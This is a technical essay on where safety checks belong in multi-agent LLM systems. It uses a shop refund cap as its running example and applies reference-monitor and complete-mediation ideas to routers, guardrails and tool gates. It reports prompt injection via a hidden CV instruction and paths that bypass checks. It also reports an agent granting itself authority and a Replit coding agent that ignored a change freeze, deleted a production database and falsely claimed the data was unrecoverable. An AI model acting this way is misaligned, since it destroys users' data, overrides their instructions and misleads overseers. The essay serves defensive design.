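# Placing Safety Invariants in the Router of a Multi-Agent System

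## Orchestrators, safety invariants and checks that cannot be skipped

A multi-agent system divides a job among several language models, each with its own instructions and its own access to other software. Many such systems have an orchestrator, a component that receives the job and decides which model works on it next. Designers often put safety rules in the orchestrator, such as requiring a person's approval for a large refund or keeping a patient's record inside the hospital. They expect everything the system does to pass through the orchestrator, so that a rule placed there covers everything. Whether it does depends at least as much on the software's architecture as on the models' good behaviour. Computer security researchers had terms for this problem half a century before anyone built systems of this kind.

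### Agents, routers and handoffs

An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can act through tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers give it a list of functions it can request. It requests one by writing a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and its parameters, such as sending a particular text to a particular address or reading a particular row of a database. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, describes a cycle in which the model takes in its context (all the text in front of it) and proposes an action, an execution layer passes the call to the software that carries it out, and the result is added to the context for the next round. The sequence of calls depends on the context and isn't fixed in advance. That context includes retrieved documents, results of earlier calls and messages from other agents,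 and some of this text is written by strangers.

Salesforce's *Scaling Beyond One Agent?*, a vendor's page, suggests splitting up an agent that serves every department of a company, because its instructions keep growing and it begins to misunderstand requests. Each of the resulting specialist agents handles one kind of work, and an orchestrator (called a supervisor in some frameworks) coordinates them. The router is the part of the orchestrator that chooses which agent acts next. It may be a model, ordinary code or both. Model routing is a separate technique that chooses which language model answers a request.

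*InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing agent systems, counts this centralised arrangement among the most widely used in practice. The orchestrator breaks the request into intermediate goals, assigns them, follows progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Some systems do most of the planning at the start. In *Kaer* (2026), a language model writes an ordered list of subtasks and gives each one to exactly one agent. A registry records which other agents may receive that agent's output. During its subtask, the agent may query models and run tools, and it chooses the tool calls itself instead of leaving them to the orchestrator.

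A handoff transfers a task, with some of its context, from one agent to another. In the software kit described in OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the model makes a handoff by calling a tool, such as transfer_to_refund_agent for a refund agent. The new agent then receives the entire conversation so far, unless the developer installs a filter, for instance one that removes all earlier tool calls. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from a second pattern, in which a manager calls specialists as tools and keeps responsibility for the reply. The choice matters for safety rules because a manager regains control each time a specialist finishes, whereas an agent that has handed over a conversation may never get it back.

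### One refund, step by step

A shop's customer service might consist of an orchestrator and three specialist agents. The account agent can read customer and order records, the mail agent can send email, and the refund agent can call a payment function. The shop has a firm rule that no customer gets more than $500 in refunds in a month without human approval.

A customer writes that a $120 pair of headphones arrived broken. The router picks the account agent, which queries the database and finds the order and $300 in refunds to the same customer earlier that month. The orchestrator then checks that the new total, $300 + $120 = $420, is under the cap. It hands the task to the refund agent, which issues the refund by calling the payment function with a customer number and an amount. The router then picks the mail agent, which sends a confirmation. A week later, in the same month, the customer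 asks for a $150 refund on a coat. This would bring the total to $570, which is over the cap, so the orchestrator stops and passes the case to a member of staff.

Everything worked, but the check and the payment were separate events. The orchestrator approved a request for $120, and the payment function received whatever amount the refund agent wrote into the call. Nothing described so far ensures that the two amounts match.

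### What makes a rule an invariant

The cap is a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of every run. Let R(c, m, t) be the total refunded to customer c in month m, up to time t, without human approval. The invariant is R(c, m, t) ≤ 500 for every customer, month and time. A check that enforces it must refuse any unapproved refund that would bring R above 500.

The same shop will also have plenty of guidelines that agents can set aside when other considerations matter more. It may prefer store credit to cash, for example, or want its agents to apologise before they ask for an order number. An agent that apologises nine times in ten is doing well, and it may have had a good reason not to on the tenth. But a cap that holds for only nine customers in ten has failed, because a cap is an invariant, and the only exceptions to an invariant are those written into it, which here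 means approval by a human.

An instruction to an agent such as "Never refund more than $500" is a guideline, however strict its wording, because the model usually follows it but nothing happens when it does not. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents that serve several users at once, uses a component outside the model for its "global hard invariant set". This component derives permissions from the organisation's declared policy, regardless of what the conversation implies, and fixes them before the agents start work.

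Prompt injection is another reason to distrust stern wording. It is text from a user or an outside source that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the file telling the model to forget its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the flaw and recommends safeguards that do not rely on a model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the security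 non-profit OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of language-model risks in August 2026, for the third year running, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP explains that teams fight it hard, so few clean attacks become public. Anyone who can send the shop a message is a potential attacker.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force set up a panel to find out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusions. The panel was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data above his clearance. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop him, so the defence has to sit in whatever controls the running of programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that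 checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of authorised references. The list can be pictured as a table with subjects (users and programs) as rows, objects (files, devices and other programs) as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the shop, the refund agent would be a subject and the payment function an object.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Textbook summaries now tend to list four properties: non-bypassable, evaluable, always invoked and tamper-proof. "Always invoked" means that the check runs every time on the path it guards, and "non-bypassable" means that no other path leads to the same place. "Evaluable" is Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. The whole system's security depends on the mechanism, so someone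 must be able to establish that it works in every case, and a good record under attack does not establish that. The Air Force sent in "tiger teams" of friendly attackers, and Anderson observed that if such a team fails to break in, one learns only that the system's security is unknown.

The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, failed these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, GCOS III. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, even while working on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not reliably serve as the check either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded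 against it. An orchestrator is also a privileged supervisor that acts for unvetted users, and if a language model does the routing, complete analysis is even less feasible than it was for GCOS.

According to Anderson, if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. The whole apparatus is called the trusted computing base, and it includes all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. "Trusted" means that people have to trust it, whether or not it is trustworthy, so designers try to keep it small. If the router enforces the refund cap, the base includes the router's code, the model behind it (if there is one) and the record of past refunds. It also includes the refund agent if that agent can write a different figure from the one the router approved.

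In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated a broader form of the requirement that the check always run. Under complete mediation, one of their eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, the system checks every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. Any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier verdict is suspect, because authority may have changed since. If a router approves a refund in the morning and a refund agent pays it in the afternoon, the payment relies on a remembered verdict. Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless there is a reason to grant it. Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the check cannot reach a verdict, is in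 the same spirit.

Some recent work on agents explicitly adopts the reference monitor and places it well below the orchestrator. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts the requests a running tool makes to the operating system. A prepared profile settles the routine requests, and a language model judges whether each of the rest is necessary and safe. The system keeps these verdicts for the remainder of the run and can extend permission for one resource to everything under the same parent. Reusing verdicts this way is sensible engineering, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine this kind of memory sceptically. In *Kairos* (2026), the monitor sits on the host machine, at the only channel through which an isolated agent can send or receive anything. The paper argues that a monitor at the point where the system dispatches tool calls covers only the actions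 an agent declares. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* likewise advises developers to authorise and validate every request in the downstream systems that carry it out, rather than rely on a model to decide what is allowed.

### Why the rules end up in the router anyway

Designers who put safety invariants in the router have respectable reasons. Salesforce sells its orchestrator as the single entry point to every agent a company deploys, which makes it an obvious place for a safety check. Salesforce's *AI agent orchestration* gives an example similar to the refund cap. When a discount exceeds policy limits, a compliance rule stops the deal and notifies a finance lead, and the contract is put on hold until it is approved.

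A central check is also easier to maintain. Without one, the shop would have to write its cap into the refund agent and any later agent that can credit an account, then update each of them when the cap goes up to $600. The orchestrator also has a fuller view of the task than any specialist. The refund agent may have only a customer number and an amount, while the orchestrator has the complaint, the account history and the plan. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists global consistency, oversight and clear points of intervention as benefits of central orchestration, and bottlenecks and a single point of failure as drawbacks. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists much the same benefits and drawbacks, and predicts that the drawbacks will appear as the number of agents grows.

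Published architectures build on these advantages. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the orchestration layer as the system's control plane and gives it a policy unit that holds the constraints. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) makes the orchestrator a "global validator" and writes its verdict as a formula: Approved equals 1 if all admissibility, consistency and coordination rules are met, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not cover actions that are never submitted for approval. Adimulam and colleagues let agents exchange messages through the orchestrator or directly, and say that the orchestration layer also supervises direct exchanges. How well the constraints hold for those exchanges depends largely on how the supervision is implemented.

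The claim to be tested is that a safety invariant in the router holds for everything the system does. It can fail in three separate ways, so it comes apart into three questions:

1. Does every relevant action reach the check? The refund agent might call the payment function twice after one handoff. Coverage in this sense is something one can measure, by comparing the actions that took effect with the actions the check examined.
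2. Does the check decide correctly? A router that is itself a model can misjudge a plain case, or obey a sentence in a customer's email.
3. Does the check have the information it needs? The sum 300 + 120 is only as good as the 300, and a refund paid an hour ago in another conversation may not be in it.

The same questions apply to the main alternatives, which are guard models (separate models that classify messages or actions as safe or unsafe) and runtime monitors (programs that evaluate a formal rule on events as they happen and can block them). Moving the check can settle the first question and leave the other two open. The monitor in *Kairos* runs on every event, but whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or block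 an effect will therefore either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

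## Four ways to build a safety check into a router

A safety check in the router takes an input, such as a customer's message or a refund request, and decides where the task goes next. The four main ways to build one are to write the rule into the orchestrator's prompt, have a model label the request and let code act on the label, put fixed triggers ahead of any model, and write the routing decision itself as code. Developers tend to call all of these gates, but in each one only part of the check runs every time regardless of what a model does, and that part may not be the one that decides whether the request is safe.

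Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, offers two distinctions for comparing such designs. A policy is strict if its author can define it precisely, often in a formal language, and fuzzy if applying it takes interpretation. Enforcement is hard if a deterministic mechanism carries it out, and soft if it depends on a model, whose answers may vary. A list of forbidden words is strict and can be enforced with a few lines of code, whereas a ban on hateful speech is fuzzy and needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement where it is the best available, as with stopping a model from flattering its users, which nobody can do deterministically. Baracaldo objects when developers enforce a strict policy softly although a hard mechanism exists. The refund cap is a very strict policy, since applying it takes one addition and one comparison.

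### A rule in the orchestrator's prompt

The simplest design is to write the refund cap as a sentence in the orchestrator's prompt. The model receives the prompt with the customer's request and the rest of the context, then chooses an agent and writes any message to pass on. The software guarantees only that the sentence is in the model's input on every turn, and no separate step applies the cap.

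Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and illustrates it with a router prompt that Google's AI search summary suggested. The router delegates to a research, writing or coding agent and then combines the results. One line of the prompt tells the model never to share personal data, always to verify claims and to use markdown formatting. The prompt lists these rules together, although a program can check the formatting and catch some personal data, such as anything shaped like a social security number, while verifying claims is open-ended. The model may fail to follow any of them. The rule about personal data is also oddly placed in the router's prompt, because the research agent would be the one typing a customer's name into a search engine.

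Baracaldo accepts such sentences as guidance, since they help a model plan, but objects to counting them as enforcement. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, make a similar complaint about medical systems and add that a model can break a prompt rule without leaving an audit trail. A model can also break a rule without being attacked. Baracaldo cites an experiment by Jha and colleagues in which agents ran into simulated errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs that hit an error, the agent went on to do something dangerous, such as getting around an access control. This rate covers only runs that hit an error, so it does not predict how often an ordinary run will fail, but missing files are common.

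Baracaldo's main example is the deletion of a production database, the live database that a business depends on. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had been building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the database anyway. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, after nine days of work. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand.

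When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked at some empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. It is more useful to know that the agent received the freeze as an instruction and that its database connection allowed deletion. This case involved a single agent and no router, but an orchestrator with the same sort of instruction would have been no better protected.

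Replit changed its software rather than the wording of its instructions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. Under this arrangement, an agent that ignores a freeze can wreck the development data, but it has no connection through which to delete the live records.

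### A model's label and a branch in code

OpenCouch, a support system with a therapeutic agent and a crisis agent, separates judging risk from routing the message. Its documentation, *Crisis Gate*, describes a check that runs on every user message before the system loads any memory, chooses an agent or writes a reply. A language model reads the message and the recent conversation, then returns a risk level, a confidence and a reason. Level 0 means safe, 1 ambiguous, 2 clear self-harm and 3 imminent danger.

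Code then sets two flags from the level. The crisis flag is true at levels 2 and 3, and the clarification flag is true only at level 1. If the crisis flag is true, the system looks up verified hotlines for the user's region, has the crisis agent reply, and logs the event. Otherwise the message takes the therapeutic route, which adds one question about the user's safety at level 1.

The code sets these flags from the level even if the model returned different ones. Suppose a user's message states a plan, the means and a time, which the documentation treats as level 3. The table shows what happens for four possible model outputs.

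| Level from the model | Crisis flag from the model | Crisis flag after the code | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | true | true | crisis |
| 3 | false | true | crisis |
| 1 | false | false | therapeutic, with a safety question |
| 1 | true | false | therapeutic, with a safety question |

In the second row, the code repairs an inconsistent answer, as its developers intended. In the third, it acts on a wrong level because it has no way to detect that the level should have been 3. The last row is worse because the model gets the flag right and the level wrong, and the code replaces the correct flag with an incorrect one. A rule that followed the more cautious of the two would send this user to the crisis agent, but it would also cause some extra false alarms.

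So a user's message can't skip the classifier or the branch after it, but whether the level is correct still depends on the model's judgment. The developers attached the check as an input guardrail, a hook that agent frameworks run only at certain points. This is still an improvement on a rule in a prompt, because the judgment happens in one known place and produces one of four values. A tester can therefore run a few thousand labelled messages through it and count the errors. The documentation lists tests of boundary cases, including idioms and denials of danger, but gives no miss rate.

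If the call to the classifier fails, the gate fails closed, meaning the software retries or reports an error and sends no unchecked reply. This delays a customer's refund, but an error message is a poor outcome for someone in danger. Showing the hotlines whenever the classifier is unavailable would arguably be safer. Guan and colleagues chose something closer to this for their medical system, which escalates the case when a model takes too long to respond.

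The shop could copy OpenCouch's design by having a model label each request "within the cap" or "over the cap" and having code send those labelled "over the cap" to staff. The code would always route requests according to their labels, but the model would be doing a sum that code could do without error. OpenCouch has a good reason to use a model because recognising a crisis is a fuzzy task, and the shop has no such reason.

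### Classifying the risk once, at the start

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reviewing medical cases. It makes its main routing decision only once, whereas OpenCouch classifies each message afresh. One model lists the kinds of expertise a case needs. Another, the agent router, assigns each expert to a tier according to the case's complexity and risk. The experts are language models with role instructions. Tier 1 has at most three experts and does the initial screening, tier 2 has at most two and gives a specialist review, and tier 3 has at most one and handles critical or ambiguous cases. Each expert returns a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning and an escalation flag.

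A case moves from tier t to tier t + 1 under the following condition:

escalate = (an agent in tier t flags the case, or the tier's consensus does) and (tier t + 1 has an agent) and (tier t + 1 accepts the case)

A case can move up only if the tier above has an agent. Developers can switch off the requirement that the upper tier accept the case, but not this one, and the system recruits no agents after the start. A low initial estimate of risk therefore limits what every later check can do. If the router classifies a case as simple and fills only tier 1, an agent there may flag a dangerous drug interaction, but the case still goes no higher, and a final model writes the verdict from tier 1's output.

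Kim and colleagues tested the system with different tiers removed. On a benchmark of harmful medical requests, safety fell most without tier 1 and least without tier 3, and they conclude that the first tier is a critical filter. Part of the difference may be due to the number of agents removed, which was three for tier 1 and one for tier 3. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which every agent had the same tier's role. The system did worse that way than with the router's mixture of roles, and it did worst when every agent had the tier 3 role. The mixture's advantage over fixed roles was a little over 3%. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier gave nearly the same safety as using them in every tier, while using them only in the highest tier did noticeably worse.

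These results support using the best model for the first look at a case, but they measure the router only indirectly. The comparison with fixed roles suggests that the router's assignments help on average, but an average can hide dangerous cases that the router rated as simple. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the router assigns the wrong tier, and they list its handling of ambiguous cases and its ability to judge complexity as still needing evaluation. A later section covers measured routing errors.

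### Fixed triggers ahead of the model

Healink, the medical system that Guan and colleagues built, answers questions from patients who already have a diagnosis and a prescription. Its first component is a Safety Router, which sorts each message into one of four categories. Signs of a life-threatening condition, such as chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts, send the patient straight to a human clinician without a generated reply. Empty, irrelevant or malicious input ends the session. Requests about appointments or bills go to non-clinical staff or software, and routine questions continue to the agents that write answers. Guan and colleagues say the emergency triggers are hard-coded clinical indicators that work independently of the language model, however the patient phrases the question.

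The independence is valuable because a trigger that looks for the words "chest pain" fires on them every time, and no hidden instruction can prevent that. The claim about phrasing is harder to accept, because a fixed trigger has to match something. A patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on his ribs may match nothing on the list, while one who writes that her chest pain has gone will set off a false alarm. OpenCouch's developers rejected pattern matching because they wanted a check that could handle negation, sarcasm, idiom and quotation. Guan and colleagues give examples of the triggers but do not explain how the system matches them to a patient's words. Some of the router's other duties, such as recognising irrelevant questions or prompt injection, would be difficult without a model.

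So nobody can skip the comparison between the question and the list, but the paper does not measure whether the list catches enough emergencies. In its largest evaluation, a language model scored answers to 400 real questions for medical authority and for agreement with what a doctor had written. Sixteen physicians also rated answers to 85 questions without knowing who had written them. They gave the best version of Healink 4.93 out of 6 for accuracy and completeness combined, against 4.33 for the doctors' own replies. These are good results for answer quality, but an emergency that the router intercepts gets no generated answer, so these scores cannot show how many it caught. The other experiments removed all or part of the memory and retrieval agents and left the router unchanged.

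Measuring the miss rate would require a separate, fairly large set of emergencies, worded as patients would word them. If a router catches all n emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% therefore takes roughly 300 emergencies with no misses.

Guan and colleagues do test a hard constraint that applies after a model has drafted an answer. Healink compares every claim about medication in the draft with the patient's prescription record and blocks any mention of a drug that the patient has not been prescribed. Removing this filter lowered agreement with the doctors' answers by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale, more than removing any other single mechanism. But the score measures how much of the doctor's information the answer contained, not how many dangerous suggestions the filter stopped.

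A shop could also use triggers, for example by sending every email that contains "chargeback" to a member of staff. That trigger would miss a customer who writes "I'll take this up with my bank". Triggers can also compare two numbers, in which case wording doesn't matter.

### Routing logic as code or a compiled specification

The refund cap suits a router written in ordinary code, which can do the arithmetic and send anything over the limit to a person. The comparison runs every time control reaches it and gives the same result for the same numbers. Besides the possible gaps in coverage and information described earlier, the risk is that someone wrote the condition incorrectly.

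Some researchers want to reduce the risk of a badly written condition by restricting the language in which people write routing rules. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim et al., 2026) starts from model routing, where crafted text can push a request towards a cheaper model with weaker safety training. It argues that developers should treat routing as a policy artifact, an explicit set of rules that others can verify, and cites *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026). That paper extends work on model routing to the routing of agents and to checks on their tool calls.

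In Chen and colleagues' language, a developer first declares signals. A signal can be a fact, such as whether the user has a certain role, or a detector's score between 0 and 1, which counts as true above a chosen threshold. A decision tree of if-else branches then maps the signals to a destination. The language has no loops, no recursion and no memory that changes as the program runs. These restrictions let the compiler, which translates the rules into working software, check properties that it could not check in general-purpose code.

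The compiler requires a final "else" branch, so every input reaches exactly one destination. It checks that every signal and destination named in the rules exists. It also looks for branches that can never run. Suppose the shop's first rule sends refunds above $500 to staff and its second sends refunds above $1,000 to a manager. Every refund above $1,000 already satisfies the first rule, so none reaches the manager. A programmer can easily overlook this error in a long file, but the compiler finds it before anyone deploys the rules.

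The "else" branch guarantees an answer, but that answer may be to let an unsafe request through. Chen and colleagues describe one awkward case. The language can group competing signals and rescale their scores to add up to 1, so at most one of two signals can exceed one half. If both start with equal scores, each ends up at exactly one half, so neither passes the test and the request goes to the default. A shop that wants its router to fail closed must make that default a refusal or a referral to staff.

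How much the compiler can prove also depends on the kind of signal. For plain facts, it can check every combination. For signals based on similarity of meaning, it needs assumptions about how the underlying model represents text. For a trained classifier that detects attacks or personal data, it can prove nothing about the scores, and developers have to rely on tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns a score of 0.05 to a real attack. The router then follows its rules correctly, lets the attack through and records the decision. OpenCouch's branch has the same limit, because even verified logic chooses the wrong route when the label it receives is wrong.

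The language also cannot enforce the refund cap by itself, because it has no mutable state and so cannot add up a customer's refunds over a month. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving such logic in a general-purpose language. Another program would have to calculate the total and supply it as a signal, and the compiler could then verify only that the router acts on that total.

Chen and colleagues' paper is a position paper. The version that chooses between models is in production, but the extensions to agents are prototypes that they have not tried on production workloads. Usefully, the same source file can generate both a routing step and a gate on individual tool calls. Such a gate could stop an agent from putting a social security number into a support ticket, even if the user has permission to create tickets. An agent workflow cannot skip a compiled routing step, because it needs the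 step's answer to continue, but the developer has to place each step in the workflow. Chen and colleagues leave everything between those steps to the orchestration framework.

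## Which actions pass through the router, and what coverage requires

A compiled routing step runs whenever a workflow reaches it, but agents can often act without reaching it. Whether a check in the router covers an action depends on how the system's parts connect, and the simplest way to find out is to draw the connections as a graph. The nodes are input sources, agents, tools, data stores and effects on the outside world, such as money leaving the shop's account. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can trigger the second or pass data to it. The check gets its own node because a router makes many decisions and usually runs a given check at only some of them.

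The check covers an effect only if every path from any input to that effect passes through the check. If an input can still reach the effect after the check's node is deleted, the check does not cover it. Compiler writers call a node that passes this test a dominator, and they have fast algorithms for finding one. Inputs include database rows, incoming emails, tool results and clock ticks as well as the customer's message, because any of them can set off an action.

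### Four paths to a payment

In the basic refund example, only the refund agent calls the payment function, and it gets its task only after the router has run the cap check. If each agent makes one call and stops, deleting the cap check would leave no route to the payment function, so the condition holds.

Three common additions break it.

| What sets off the payment | Path | Crosses the cap check? |
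|---|---|---|
| A normal request | customer → router → cap check → refund agent → payment function | yes |
| A direct message between specialists | customer → router → account agent → refund agent → payment function | no |
| A scheduled job | clock → retry job → payment function | no |
| A tool result | payment function → refund agent → payment function | no |

A direct message from the account agent to the refund agent saves a trip through the orchestrator. The customer's complaint did pass through the router, but the router was only arranging a lookup then, which didn't require the cap check. Passing through the router therefore doesn't guarantee that the check runs.

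The scheduled job is a program that runs every night and retries payments that timed out. Suppose the $120 refund for the headphones went through but the confirmation got lost. The job pays it again, which brings the month's total to $300 + $120 + $120 = $540. No agent made a decision that night, and the router wasn't involved. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for gating agents' actions, lists retries and background workers among the routes that enforcement must cover. It also lists alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming library, and commands that an agent runs in a shell.

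In the last path, the payment function returns a confirmation of the $120 refund and a note that the same order has $90 in refundable shipping. The refund agent then calls the function again to refund the shipping, which raises the total from $420 to $510 even though the approval covered only the headphones.

*Agentproof* (2026) implements the graph condition in software. It extracts a graph from workflow code written in several popular agent frameworks and flags any path from the entry point to a sensitive tool that skips a required human approval. This can expose a bad branch before the workflow runs, whereas a runtime check may miss it if no test triggers it. But this kind of analysis can only follow paths that appear in the workflow's definition. The shop's retry job is probably in a separate program, where the analysis would not find it.

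### Putting the check in front of the effect

All four paths end at the payment function, so a check directly in front of it covers them all. The check may not cover every way of giving a customer money, because the mail agent may be able to send gift codes and the account agent may be able to edit a balance.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes tests for this kind of gap. A rule holds only if every tool that can produce the forbidden effect goes through the check, so the completeness of enforcement depends on the set of tools, and adding rules doesn't improve it. The tests also exposed a subtler defect in a rule that required someone to grant authority before a release. The agent had access to the tool that grants authority. It granted itself authority and then made the release, which the check allowed. The developers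 fixed this by recording who issued each grant and ignoring any that came from the agent.

The refund cap has the same weakness because it makes an exception for human approval. An agent that can write "approved" in the customer's record can exceed the cap even if every payment passes through the check. A useful graph therefore also shows arrows into the check from everything that can change the approval record or the month's running total.

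*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes complete mediation depend on isolation, meaning that the agent has no other way to act. For the shop, this would mean keeping the payment key inside the process that runs the check, where no agent can read it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) includes a small demonstration of a bypass. Its reference implementation requires a signed permit for each protected action, and as a control it adds one direct path around the permit system. The forbidden effect then occurs, although every permit and receipt on the normal path is correct. The result is unsurprising, but the test is worth copying because the shop can use it to find out whether a bypass would show up in its logs.

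*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the other routes by family, including files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories and software packages, and pairs each family with a test that the obvious bypass fails. It also lists delegation. An agent that can't issue refunds may still be able to ask one that can, so permission to delegate is indirectly permission to do whatever the other agent can do.

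A graph with no gaps is necessary for a guarantee, but it isn't sufficient. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes controlled experiments that separate the routing of messages from the authorisation and execution of actions. When every protected action goes through a verifier, the verifier rejects every invalid proof of authority. But a compromised agent with a valid signature can still sign a false statement that satisfies the policy. For example, if the account agent reports no earlier refunds when there were $300, a correctly placed cap check will approve a $400 payment.

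### Where OpenAI's guardrails run

Agent frameworks offer ready-made places to attach checks, so developers don't always choose where their checks run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the limits of these places in the company's Agents SDK, a software kit for building systems of agents. An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first to act, and an output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final reply. Tool guardrails cover only the function tools that a developer has attached them to.

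In the shop, the orchestrator comes first and the mail agent may well come last. The refund agent sits in the middle, where neither kind of agent-level guardrail runs. If a developer attaches an input guardrail to the refund agent, the code will look protected, but the guardrail won't run when the agent receives its task by handoff. For checks around every tool call, OpenAI tells developers not to rely on agent-level guardrails alone and to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

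OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes two limits on coverage. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the guardrail trips. If the first agent can issue refunds, it may already have sent the money. Developers can switch to a blocking mode, which makes the agent wait. Tool guardrails apply only to function tools that developers define, not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in ones for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. An agent with a shell and a payment key could therefore pay a customer from the command line without triggering any guardrail on the payment function.

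When developers attach human approval to a tool, the run pauses when that tool is called, even if the call comes after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another. However, in *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in five of six agent frameworks, an approval pause held back its own branch of the work but not actions running in parallel.

### OpenAgentFlow and the edge of its instrumentation

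The graph condition is harder to meet when agents act through several channels, such as phone-screen taps and tool calls. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single checkpoint for all of them. Software attached to each channel intercepts a pending action and converts it into a standard record of who is acting, on what, with what data, and where the data came from. The checkpoint compares this record with the policy and with earlier events in the session, then allows the action, denies it, rewrites it or refers it for further review.

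The session history is used to catch violations spread over several steps that each look harmless. In the paper's example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each agent is doing its normal job, so a router that judged each handoff separately might find nothing wrong. OpenAgentFlow's checkpoint records sensitive values when agents first read them, so it can recognise one in an outgoing email.

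Chen, Zhao and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "boundary-scoped", meaning that it covers only actions that go through the instrumented channels. The checkpoint's history has the same limit. If an agent reads a private phone number through an uninstrumented app, the checkpoint has no record of it. The checkpoint does examine a later email containing the number, but may let it pass because nothing marks the number as private. A gap in coverage where data comes in can therefore cause a wrong decision where data goes out, even if every email is checked.

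On 300 constructed cases, OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.4% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 7.8% of the safe ones. In 100 live runs on an emulated Android phone, it blocked 82.5% of attacks and 3.5% of safe actions. Live agents sometimes deviated from their scripts, so part of the difference may come from inaccurate labels. The reported rates exclude two of the 100 runs, which left no usable record. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how accurately the checkpoint classifies actions, but they are the most relevant runs for coverage, because an agent that leaves no record may have done nothing or may have acted outside the instrumentation.

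### Leaks in messages between agents

A spending cap limits one kind of effect, but almost any message can break a confidentiality rule, such as one that keeps a patient's record inside the hospital. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often private data spreads inside a system of two agents, a coordinator and a worker. Its 1,000 scenarios are set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the task needs only three of them. Scheduling an appointment, for instance, requires the patient's name and preferred times but no diagnosis. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models from 2024, which produced 4,979 usable runs, and counted a leak whenever a field the task didn't need appeared in a channel.

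Private data leaked through the final output in 27.2% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7%, and through messages between the agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked inside the system but not through the output. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as output audits missing 41.7% of violations, which understates the share missed. Only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere, so an audit of outputs would have passed about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

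These leaks occurred in messages that a central coordinator sent or received. Routing everything through the coordinator didn't prevent them, because nothing there compared the content of a message with what the recipient needed. The researchers also describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent for verification, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

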